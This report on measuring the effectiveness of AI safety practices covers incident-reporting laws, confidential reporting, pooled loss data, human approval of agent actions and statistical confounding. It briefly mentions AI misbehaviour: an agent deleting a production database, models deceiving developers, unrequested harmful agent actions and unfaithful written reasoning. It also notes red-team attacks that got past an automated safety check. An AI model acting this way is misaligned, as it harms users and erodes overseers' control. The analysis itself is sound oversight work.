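Some governments have imposed reporting duties anyway. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found four jurisdictions with mandates specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York followed in December 2025, when its governor signed the RAISE Act. Members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333 in June 2026.

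| Law or bill | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Safety practices in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulators | Not a required item |
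| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office, and national regulators where appropriate | A voluntary code asks which safeguards failed or were bypassed |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Injury or death from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Not a required item |
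| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not a required item |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Voluntary at first | A wide range, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes | Not settled | Federal government | Not settled |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, so the start date for these reports may have changed. The duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

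These laws have produced little so far, and neither state had to publish any figures by December 2026. California's reporting duty began in January 2026, but its emergency office doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. New York's duty starts only in January 2027.

The thresholds in California and New York are high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The coding agent that deleted a company's production database would not have met either state's threshold. Events that do meet them are rare, so a regulator might learn of a new danger from the reports but will have too few to compare practices.

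California's form is also too short for that purpose. Developers must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether they were using the model internally. They must separately publish a safety framework, so an analyst could look up what a company had promised to do, but not whether it was doing it when the incident happened. The EU's voluntary code is better here because developers who follow it report on safeguards that failed. Neither requires developers to report how much people used the model, so a regulator couldn't calculate an incident rate from the reports alone.

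H.R. 9333 could avoid some of these gaps because it tries to define the full range of events, including vulnerabilities, misuse, and near misses, though it doesn't call them that. McGregor likes its voluntary starting points but expects a difficult political fight over definitions and thresholds.

Experience in other industries suggests that the exact definition of a reportable incident matters a great deal. Some US states used to exempt breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The same research found that making companies report breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1%, perhaps because it deterred carelessness. If so, mandatory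 reporting can reduce harm even when nobody learns much from the reports.

An AI developer could exploit an obvious loophole by arguing that a user's own decision caused the harm, much as car makers used to tell US regulators that a fault wasn't related to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for that same fault.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has found a way to get people to report their own mistakes. A pilot who misreads a chart and descends too low can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the report against the pilot. The FAA can also waive the penalty for an unintentional violation it learns about some other way, if the pilot filed a report within ten days. These protections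 don't cover crimes or accidents.

A pilot who has made a mistake therefore gains by reporting it. The system has received over 2 million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that had not been found through any other source. If five pilots report misreading a chart in the same way, its publisher can redraw it.

These reports are good for finding causes, but like the public AI incident databases, they can't provide rates, because we usually don't know what share of their mistakes pilots report. Researchers do occasionally estimate the share of incidents that get reported. For example, a study cited in a longer version of Wei and Heim (2025) estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA through at least one of its reporting systems, so 910 reports would imply about 1,000 collisions. Nobody has a similar estimate for mistakes by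 AI agents.

Detection bias would also affect comparisons of practices, because deployers that review an agent's actions will notice more near misses to report. The reports could still be valuable if they showed, for example, that after the first hour of a shift employees approve payments without reading them.

The aviation system is hard to copy. The US railroad regulator set up a close imitation, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. They compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

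But legal protection might increase reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports in discovery. The survey measured only stated intentions, though the result fits with how lawyers behaved in the cyber study.

A single system can't easily both protect people who report and punish them. Wei and Heim find that systems with both aims are rare, and suggest separate ones. The think tank CSIS has proposed a US incident database with two tracks that would draw on the aviation model. In such a design, the confidential track would suit near misses and candid accounts of causes. Serious harms would belong on a mandatory track, because a company shouldn't be able to avoid liability for a death by reporting it. The mandatory track would also be better for calculating incident rates, provided it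 collected usage data.

Near misses would probably make up most of the reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents have a similar pattern, a database limited to serious harm would miss nearly all the occasions when a safety practice was tested.

### Attempts to pool loss data

Each report describes a single event, and no company has enough data on its own to judge whether a control works. In the US, the idea of a shared collection is more than ten years old. *Cybersecurity Insurance*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an early working group of insurers and corporate security chiefs that discussed an anonymous repository of cyber incidents.

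In late 2023, CISA announced that it would relaunch the group with a narrower aim. According to CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance and Data Analysis Working Group Re-Envisioned*, members would work with a Stanford University research group to link anonymised losses to security controls and find out which controls work. AI safety now needs almost exactly this kind of study. An executive at the insurer Coalition told TechTarget that the group would first have to define what it could add, perhaps as a voluntary store of data.

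By December 2026, the group appeared to have published no results. CISA has moved the announcement to its archive, with a note that it may not reflect current policy. It doesn't seem to have announced that the group has closed, so the project may have ended or may be continuing without public updates.

Conditions for such cooperation have worsened. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security shut down a council that had let companies and agencies discuss vulnerabilities confidentially, as Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported. Oil and gas leaders then refused to share the findings of a cyber working group, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), which tracks US cyber policy, also blames lapsed contracts and weaker liability protections for straining trust. The insurance group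 needed the same kind of trust, though it may not have relied on the council.

Insurers have tried to pool data themselves through CyberAcuView, a company that several large cyber insurers founded in 2021. Its recent public work has focused more on questionnaires than on losses. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS, CyberAcuView New Tool Bridges Cybersecurity and Insurance for SMBs* (2025) announced a tool that matches a standard list of basic controls with the questions insurers commonly ask small businesses. This is a useful step because insurers can't combine their records if one asks whether a firm uses backups and another asks whether it has restored data from a backup this year.

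Competition makes insurers reluctant to go much further. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance*, a study funded by Coalition, Mauro and Grossman (2025) point out that an insurer with a new insight into controls can set better prices and profit from it. They count this as an advantage because it rewards insurers for learning. But an insurer that learns which control halves its claims also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

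### Adding up figures that nobody can read

Researchers at MIT have built a system that lets companies pool figures without showing them to anyone, including the researchers. Each company encrypts its data before sending it. The system adds up the encrypted figures, and the companies then use their own keys to decrypt only the totals, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*.

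A simpler method illustrates how to add up numbers while keeping each one secret. Suppose three AI developers had 3, 8 and 1 incidents. Each developer splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to that count, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | −12 | 5 | 3 |
| Developer B | −4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
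| Developer C | 7 | −9 | 3 | 1 |
| Total received | 13 | −15 | 14 | 12 |

Each developer publishes only the total of its column. The three totals add up to 12, the correct number of incidents. Developer A never sees enough pieces to work out whether B had 8 incidents and C had 1, or the other way round.

The first MIT pilot covered 50 security incidents at seven large companies (a later paper says six) with an average of 50,000 employees. The costliest failures were in blocking malware, closing unauthorised network ports and managing logs, each with total losses above $1 million. Every company said it blocked unauthorised ports, so a yes-or-no question about this control would have found no difference between them. Yet attacks through such ports caused many of the expensive losses.

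*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a larger pilot with 25 US firms from one industry. The firms rated how fully they had adopted 22 controls and entered their losses from January 2021 to June 2023. They reported only four incidents above the $5,000 threshold, with total losses of $580,000. That is 0.064 incidents per firm per year, at an average cost of $145,000 per incident.

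For each incident, the firm named up to five controls that had failed, and the system divided the loss equally among them. Failure to evaluate employees' skills accounted for $325,000 of the losses, training for $90,000, and multi-factor authentication for $15,000. Because there were only four incidents, one different event could have reversed this order. The other 17 controls had no losses, which might mean that they worked well or that no attacker had tested them.

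Reynolds and colleagues used these figures to build a model that predicts a firm's losses from its controls. It predicts that a firm whose weighted score is 35% below the group's average will lose $49,723 a year, and one 35% above it $1,732. The researchers couldn't see which firms had the losses, so they assumed that the largest losses belonged to firms with poor security and the smallest to firms with good security, then drew a curve through three points. The almost 30-fold difference between the two predictions is therefore not evidence that the controls reduce losses, because the researchers built the model on the assumption that they do.

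They acknowledge these limits and say they are still developing the tools to correlate controls with losses. The firms had also volunteered and were probably more careful than most. Several participants were surprised at how small the losses were and suspected this was the reason. Researchers also can't clean the data in the usual way. If a firm mistakenly enters a loss in thousands of dollars, no researcher will see the odd figure and ask about it.

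The method could do more than the pilots did, because a rate ratio requires only four totals. Suppose a group of companies that deploy AI agents each enter their number of incidents and the number of tasks their agents performed. Companies with human approval use one pair of boxes and companies without it use another, with zeros in the pair that doesn't apply. If the totals are 12 incidents in 6 million tasks with approval and 20 incidents in 4 million tasks without it, the frequencies are 2 and 5 per million and the rate ratio is 0.4. No company has revealed its own record. To allow for differences between companies, the organisers could add separate boxes for sectors such as banking and retail, though each box would then cover fewer companies.

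Publishing separate incident totals for developers with and without a practice can reveal an individual developer's figures when either group is small. If only one developer lacks the practice, the "without" totals are that developer's figures. If two lack it, each can subtract its own figures to learn the other's. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it would be safer to publish totals for all of them together, such as the number of attempts to steal model weights. Those totals could help readers estimate how common a threat is, but they wouldn't show which practice stops it.

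Taylor Reynolds, who helped to develop the system, said after the first pilot that data from 70 or 80 companies would be enough to put a dollar figure on the failure of particular defences. At the rate in the second pilot, 80 firms would have about five incidents a year in total. AI deployers might collect more useful data if they also counted near misses, which are more common than incidents and less embarrassing to report when nobody else can read the entries.

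Encryption can stop competitors and researchers from seeing a company's figures, but a court can still order the company to hand over its own copy. To enter "one incident, approval switched off", somebody at the bank must first find out and record that approval was off, and the bank's lawyers would have the same objection as before. Encrypted pooling would therefore work best alongside a law that protects such records from discovery, or for facts that companies already log automatically.

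## Recording which practices were really in force

A company willing to share its records still has to decide what to write down. The question "Do you red-team your AI system?" is vague, as is a similar question about human oversight. Suppose that at half of the companies that answer yes, two engineers spent an afternoon trying to trick the chatbot before its launch, which did not reduce incidents. The other half pay outside testers to attack the chatbot every quarter and fix the problems found, which halves incidents. The measured rate ratio for red-teaming will be 0.75, so the quarterly testing will look half as effective as it is.

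A yes-or-no question can also put a careful firm in the wrong group. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a focus group with 12 cyber insurance professionals, some of whom complained about rigid forms. One example was a question asking whether a firm runs penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into its systems) "on a quarterly basis". A firm that tests every month may have to answer no.

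### Human approval in measurable parts

Both of the invented banks below have an AI agent that pays suppliers, and both would say that they use human approval.

| Measure | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that need approval | Those above $10,000 | All |
| Share of payments a person decides on | 4% | 100% |
| Median time per decision | 90 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Share refused | 6% | 0.2% |
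| Fake bad payments caught in a test | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Which bank has the better practice depends on whether we count the number of bad payments or the money at risk. If 10% of bad payments are above $10,000, Bank A stops 8.5% of all bad payments and Bank B stops 15%. But if those large payments make up 80% of the money at risk, Bank A protects 68% of the money and Bank B protects 15%.

Bank B is plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests from a coding agent that used to ask for approval of most commands. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one normal request partway through each session, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session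 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that bypasses approval. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and users were as inattentive as the testers, approval would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6%). The share would be even lower because about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request.

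Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, which replaces most approvals with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they may have cared less about what happened to it. Still, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he points out that the automated check misses 11%.

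The results don't mean that human approval is useless in general. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. An analyst should record plan approval and command approval separately because they are different practices.

Some parts of human review are harder to measure. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects reviewers to have the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge an AI system's decisions. A log can show that an employee approved a payment in three seconds, but not that her manager complains whenever she refuses one.

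### Four ways to record a practice

An analyst can learn about a practice by asking the firm, looking from outside, sending in an auditor, or reading the system's own logs. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Ease of misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Low | Every applicant and any practice, on the day of the application | Easy, by mistake or on purpose |
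| Outside scan | Low, even if repeated weekly | Every firm, but only systems that are visible from the internet | Hard |
| Audit or certificate | High | Few firms, but includes internal practices | Harder, though a firm may prepare for the visit |
| Logs | Low once the system keeps them, but combining firms' logs takes work | Every logged action, all year | Hard if nobody can edit them |

Cyber insurers have relied mostly on applicants' own reports of their security controls, the method that is easiest to get wrong. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed nine UK underwriters. Eight used forms that applicants filled in themselves, seven also phoned applicants, three used external audits, and one used on-site audits. Discounts for reported controls could reach 25% of the premium, which gives applicants a reason to say they have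 them.

For small firms, the form may be the only record an insurer has of their practices. Focus group participants told Nurse and colleagues that insurers have too many small clients to assess each one in detail, and that close scrutiny would drive those clients to other insurers.

Recording software settings is an inexpensive middle option. Since May 2026, administrators on the automation platform UiPath have been able to block anyone from publishing an agent that has no human approval step. A dated copy of that setting is better evidence than a ticked box on a form, but it shows only that an approval step existed.

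Logs are the only one of the four that can show how approvers behave all year. They can also cover far more activity than an auditor could, and one Anthropic study used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The most useful entries are the agent's actions and the approver's decisions. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the agent's reasoning. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect the steps it took, so an analyst should treat it as an unverified explanation.

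Logs can also connect a practice to harm. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is closer to outcome data than most data developers publish. But these are shares of flagged sessions, not rates of harm, and auto mode's share would be lower if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions.

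### How a false answer comes to light

International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in early 2022. It answered yes when asked whether it required multi-factor authentication for "administrative or privileged access". In March, its president signed a statement that the company required multi-factor authentication for administrators' access to its servers. The $1 million policy began on 4 April, and ransomware hit the company in May.

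Travelers then investigated and alleged that ICS used authentication only on its firewall, not on the servers the attackers had reached, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. In August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the start (Insurance Journal, 2022), so it paid ICS nothing for the attack.

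No court decided whether ICS had answered falsely. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, argued before the settlement that Travelers might struggle to prove it. The first question didn't mention servers. The signed statement did, but someone who needs a security badge to enter the server room and a password to log in is arguably using two factors. Because the meaning of a yes is open to dispute, an analyst can't safely assume that all yes answers describe the same practice.

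If the attackers had chosen another company, Travelers would probably never have checked, and ICS would have gone into the data as a firm that used authentication and had no claim. It makes sense for insurers to wait, because checking everyone means paying to audit firms that never file a claim. But waiting makes the errors in their data depend on which firms suffered a loss.

Suppose a practice halves the share of firms with a claim, from 4% a year to 2%. An insurer covers 1,000 firms that say they use the practice and 1,000 that say they don't, but 300 of the firms that say they use it don't. The 700 actual users will file 14 claims and the 300 false reporters will file 12. The insurer investigates every claim and finds those 12 false answers. The other 288 stay hidden, and the measured effect depends on what the insurer does with the 12 it found.

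| Treatment of the 12 firms | Claims among "yes" firms | Claims among "no" firms | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as "yes" | 26 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 0.65 |
| Delete their voided policies | 14 of 988 | 40 of 1,000 | 0.35 |
| Move them to "no" | 14 of 988 | 52 of 1,012 | 0.28 |

The true ratio is 0.5. Leaving false answers uncorrected makes the practice look weaker than it is, which could partly explain why partial authentication seemed to do so little in Marsh McLennan's comparison. Correcting only the answers of firms that had a claim makes the practice look much stronger than it is.

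A better solution is to check a random sample of firms that answered yes, whether or not they had a claim. If 30 out of 100 turn out not to use the practice, the analyst can work back from the observed claim rate of 2.6% to the true rate of 2% for firms that do use it. This assumes that firms with false answers have claims as often as firms that honestly answered no. In *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS*, the lawyers Bortnick and Meer also recommend more checking before a loss, advising firms to have evidence ready for their answers and insurers to use outside scans and penetration tests.

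### What AI records contain today

AIUC-1, the standard that the insurer AIUC uses to certify AI agents, is the most detailed attempt so far to turn AI safety practices into requirements an auditor can check. The July 2026 text accompanies *Response to Consultation*, AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Each requirement lists what a company should do and what it may do.

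Under the certification standard, a company should restrict its agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its actions, but requiring human approval of sensitive actions and logging who approved what are optional. A company could apparently get a certificate without any human approval, so an analyst who compared certified with uncertified agents would learn little about that practice.

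A separate, optional requirement covers human review of high-risk outputs. According to myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, which reproduces the requirement, auditors check it every 12 months, and typical evidence is a policy document or a screenshot of the detection settings. Tracking how long reviewers take is supplemental. The typical evidence would show that a company had set up human review, but not that anyone did it carefully in the following months.

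AIUC-1 provides better evidence of when practices were in force. It requires outside testers to check at least every three months for harmful outputs, invented facts and unauthorised actions, and says companies should document who approved changes such as a new model or a removed safeguard. An analyst with access to these results and records could see how an agent's defences varied over the year, which the certificate alone wouldn't show.

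Other certification schemes may record more about how fully a practice was in place. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, has drafted a requirement about people's ability to intervene in an AI system's actions. Assessors would look at the written policy, how the organisation measures the control's effectiveness, and how it deals with problems. Scores on each of these would be more useful to an analyst than a record that the organisation passed.

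Insurers could improve their questionnaires quickly, since questions are easy to change. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that underwriters should stop asking whether a firm uses AI and ask what the system has authority to do, what approvals it needs, and which outside systems it can change. The answers would show how much authority and oversight the system has on paper, but only at the time of the application, and a firm may not know how often its staff bypass the approval step. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's website, suggests that insurers review clients' documents on testing and risk reduction, but these may also describe procedures that nobody follows.

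Developers publish two main kinds of document about their safety practices. Safety frameworks are dated, but they record what a company promised to do, not when it did it. System cards, which developers publish with new models, give test results and describe the safeguards at release, so they often show how fully a practice was in force, but only on that date.

System cards are more useful for comparing models than for comparing deployers. If 500 banks use the same model, they share the same system card, so it can't explain why some have more incidents than others. AIUC has a commercial interest in reviews of individual deployments, but it is right that system cards and developers' certificates don't show whether a particular deployment is properly set up.

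### Matching a practice to the date of an incident

A software firm could have correctly told its insurer on 1 January 2026 that its programmers approved each Claude Code command, but that practice could have changed during the policy year without anyone at the firm deciding to change it. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of an automated check that could replace this approval. Anthropic made the check available to all users on 10 July, and from 14 August new sessions on several plans used it by default unless the user had already chosen another setting.

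Anthropic also strengthened the automated check after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, and the share of test attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. A record that lists only "auto mode" would not distinguish the weaker version from the stronger one.

Using the January answer can cause a large error. Suppose a group of banks all require human approval until 30 June and then drop it. Their agents have 60 incidents in 60 million tasks before the change and 80 incidents in 40 million tasks after it. The frequencies are 1 and 2 per million, so the rate ratio is 0.5. An analyst who uses the January answers would count all 140 incidents and all 100 million tasks as having happened with approval, which gives 1.4 incidents per million. Other banks that never required approval have 2 incidents per million, so comparing the two groups gives a ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

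The opposite error is to blame a practice for an incident that happened before the practice was adopted. ICS told Travelers that it had improved its security since an earlier attack in December 2020, so an analyst shouldn't match that attack with the practices listed in the 2022 application.

### A sample record

The record below is for an invented bank whose agent pays suppliers. It covers a period in which nothing important changed. When the bank changes the model, the agent's permissions or the approval rule, it closes this record and opens a new one.

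| Field | Entry | Use to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Bank no. 417, 2,000 employees | Comparison with similar banks |
| Period | 1 March to 13 August 2026 | Matching incidents to the practice |
| System | Model and agent versions | Separating the practice from a model update |
| Permissions | Can pay existing suppliers up to $50,000; cannot add suppliers | Comparing agents that can do similar damage |
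| Exposure | 412,000 proposed payments | Denominator of the incident rate |
| Approval rule | A person decides on every payment above $1,000 | Defining the practice |
| Payments the rule covered | 120,000 | Intended coverage |
| Payments a person decided on | 114,000 | Gaps in practice |
| Median time and share refused | 11 seconds; 0.8% | Signs of attention |
| Test with fake invoices | Approvers caught 14 of 40 on 6 June | Quality of the checks |
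| Other practices | Daily payment cap; outside tests on 2 May and 1 August | Avoiding credit to the wrong practice |
| Source of each entry | Logs, except the test (internal audit) | Repeating the analysis with only the best data |
| Reason the period ended | Bank raised the approval threshold to $5,000 | Start of the next record |
| Incident | Agent paid 12 forged invoices from 9 July; bank found out on 2 September | Counting the harm in the right period |
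| Approval during the incident | A person approved 9; 2 were below $1,000; 1 went through while the approval step was down | Distinguishing a failed check from a missing one |
| Loss | $84,000, of which the bank recovered $30,000 | Severity |
| Detection | A supplier complained | Detection bias |
| Near misses | Approvers refused 31 forged invoices | Harm the practice prevented |

The incident belongs to this period even though the bank discovered it in the next one. It also counts as an incident with human approval, although no one approved three of the payments, because the aim is to judge how the bank's rule worked in practice, including its gaps.

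Several fields are more informative together. Approvers refused 31 forged invoices and are known to have approved 9, which suggests they catch 78% of forgeries. In the test, they caught only 35% of the fake invoices, though these may have been unusually convincing. If 35% is right, approvers saw about 89 forged invoices and approved about 58, of which the bank has found only 9.

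## Separating the effect of a practice from the kind of organisation that adopts it

Suppose an insurer has accurate records for 2,000 companies that deploy AI agents, and half of the companies require human approval. Over a year, 6.8% of the companies with approval have an incident, compared with 4.8% of those without. The rate ratio is 1.42. An analyst who compared only these rates would conclude that human approval leads to more incidents.

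But some of these companies use their agents far more than others.

| Deployers | Human approval | Companies | Companies with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-volume | Yes | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| High-volume | No | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Low-volume | Yes | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Low-volume | No | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| All | Yes | 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% |
| All | No | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

Approval cuts incidents by a third among both high-volume and low-volume deployers. Companies with approval are still more likely to have an incident overall, because 80% of them are high-volume deployers, compared with 20% of companies without it. High-volume deployers are four times as likely as low-volume ones to have an incident, with or without approval. Volume is therefore a confounder, and statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

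To remove the effect of volume, the analyst can estimate how many of the 2,000 companies would have an incident if all of them used approval and how many would if none did. If all used it, 8% of the high-volume deployers and 2% of the low-volume ones would have an incident, or 100 companies in total. If none did, the total would be 120 + 30 = 150. The rate ratio is 100 / 150 = 0.67.

Real deployers could easily follow this pattern, since a company whose agents handle millions of tasks has more reason to pay for approval. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests that highly automated deployers may also differ from others in how much risk they will accept and how closely regulators watch them.

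### When well-run firms adopt everything

Confounding can also make a useless practice look good. Suppose there are 1,000 well-run deployers, of which 2% have an incident each year, and 1,000 badly run ones, of which 6% do. If 900 of the well-run deployers and 300 of the badly run ones buy a safety certificate that has no effect, 3% of certified deployers will have an incident each year, compared with 5.5% of uncertified ones.

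Of the 1,200 companies with a certificate, 36 (3%) have an incident, compared with 44 (5.5%) of the 800 without one. The rate ratio is 0.55, so the certificate seems to prevent almost half of all incidents.

Well-run companies probably do more testing, logging and staff training. An analyst who tests one practice at a time, as Marsh McLennan did, will then credit each practice with the benefits of good management. The analyst can adjust for management quality, as for task volume, but an insurer can count tasks much more easily than it can measure how well a company is run.

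IBM (2026), which sponsors a yearly study of data breaches, writes that companies using AI and automation in their security operations "cut breach costs" by almost $2 million on average. The figure seems to be a simple difference in average costs between companies that use these tools and companies that don't. Companies that can afford the tools may also have larger security teams, which would lower their breach costs anyway. IBM sells security software, so it has an interest in readers believing that the tools caused the difference.

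### Practices that follow an incident, and firms that insurers turn away

Companies often adopt a practice because something has just gone wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies deploying AI agents have badly designed ones and a 20% chance of an incident each year, while the other 900 have a 2% chance. In the first year, 38 companies have an incident, and all 38 introduce an approval step in response that has no effect on risk. In the second year, about 11.5% of them have another incident, compared with 3.5% of the rest. The approval step would appear to more than triple the risk because companies with badly designed agents are overrepresented among those that adopted it.

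The 38 companies might conclude the opposite because of regression to the mean. They were all unlucky enough to have an incident in the first year, and most would have had a quieter second year whatever they did. Only about four had an incident in the second year, which makes the approval step seem to have prevented nearly nine in ten. An analyst can reduce both errors by comparing companies with similar incident histories.

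An insurer's choice of clients can hide the effect of a safety practice. Suppose approval halves the chance of an incident, from 2% to 1% at companies whose other safeguards are good and from 6% to 3% at the rest. The insurer accepts every applicant with approval, half of which have good safeguards elsewhere, but accepts applicants without approval only if their other safeguards are good. Both groups of clients then have an incident rate of 2%, so approval appears to have no effect. The insurer could estimate the real effect by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, though it would have to be willing to lose some money on them.

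### When a practice changes how much harm people notice

Medicine has an unusually clear example of detection bias. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through the skin. Anaesthetists use it to spot hypoxaemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen, before it does damage. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five randomised trials of the device during and after surgery.

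In the largest trial, staff found hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) in 7.9% of patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without. This 20-fold difference presumably arose because staff missed most cases in the second group, where they had to detect low oxygen by looking at the patient or testing blood samples.

In two smaller trials, every patient wore an oximeter, and the researchers hid the readings of one group from the staff. Hypoxaemia was less common among patients whose readings the staff could see, by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in the recovery room in one of these trials. Cote, Rolf and Liu (1991) found that 31 children had a major drop in oxygen when staff couldn't see the readings, compared with 12 when they could.

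A deployer could test an AI monitoring tool in the same way. It could run the tool on all its agents but show its staff the alerts for only half of them, then use the tool's records to count the incidents in each half. Someone would still have to be able to step in if the tool detected something dangerous in the half without visible alerts, which would weaken the comparison a little.

When the groups can't be measured equally, an analyst can still work out how far unreported incidents could change the answer, as Srivastava and Sah recommend. Suppose deployers that keep full logs report 20 incidents and an equal number of deployers without full logs report 40, a ratio of 0.5. If each group reports between half and all of its incidents, the true ratio could be anywhere from 20 / 80 = 0.25 to 40 / 40 = 1. This range is wide, but it rules out logging being harmful, provided that each group does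 report at least half of its incidents.

### IBM's 97%

IBM (2025) reported that 97% of organisations that had a breach of an AI model or application lacked AI access controls, which limit who can use an AI system. It concluded that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". The 97% doesn't support this, because IBM didn't report what share of organisations without such a breach also lacked these controls.

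The next table shows how much depends on that missing share.

| Lack controls, among firms with no AI breach | Odds of an AI breach without controls, relative to the odds with them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 97% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.3 |

If 97% of the other firms also lack controls, there is no association. A high share is quite plausible for 2025, when many companies had only just started using AI. In the same study, 63% of organisations had no finished AI governance policy.

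All 600 organisations in IBM's study had suffered a data breach of some kind. Of these, 78 (13%) reported an AI breach, and only about two of those 78 had access controls. Another 8% of the 600 didn't know whether they had had an AI breach. IBM could use the remaining 474 or so as a comparison group if it asked them about access controls. The comparison would be imperfect, since they had all been breached in some other way, but much better than none.

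The 2026 edition has the same gap. It covers 602 organisations, again all of them breached, and more than 20% reported an AI breach. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that 92% of these had inadequate access controls. The law firm Alston & Bird also describes them as lacking "adequate" controls. That wording adds a difficulty, because a company that has just had an AI breach will probably judge its controls inadequate whatever they were. The fall from 97% to 92% could reflect this change in wording, or more companies adopting controls in general.

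### Fairer comparisons, from weakest to strongest

Grouping solved the opening example because only one trait mattered. With ten traits, most groups would contain hardly any companies, so analysts use regression, which estimates the contribution of each trait from all the companies at once. A simple version for AI agents might be:

$$\log(\text{incidents per task}) = a + b \times \text{approval} + c \times \text{bank} + d \times \text{past incidents}$$

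Here "approval" is 1 for companies that have approval and 0 for the rest, and "bank" is 1 for banks and 0 for other companies. If the estimate of b is −0.4, the rate ratio for approval is e^−0.4 = 0.67.

Regression works only if the analyst has measured every important difference between adopters and the rest. Analysts can look for a missing difference by checking a harm that the practice couldn't affect. Approval of an agent's payments shouldn't prevent laptop thefts, so if banks that require approval also have fewer laptops stolen, they are probably better run in ways the regression doesn't account for. Firms with multi-factor authentication have a lower rate of ransom payments, which is a real example of this warning sign.

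Matching pairs each adopter with a similar company that hasn't adopted the practice. An insurer could pair banks that use the same AI model, run a similar number of tasks and had the same number of incidents last year. In the opening example, it could form 200 high-volume pairs and 200 low-volume ones. We would expect incidents at 20 of the 400 companies with approval and 30 of the 400 without it, which again gives a ratio of 0.67.

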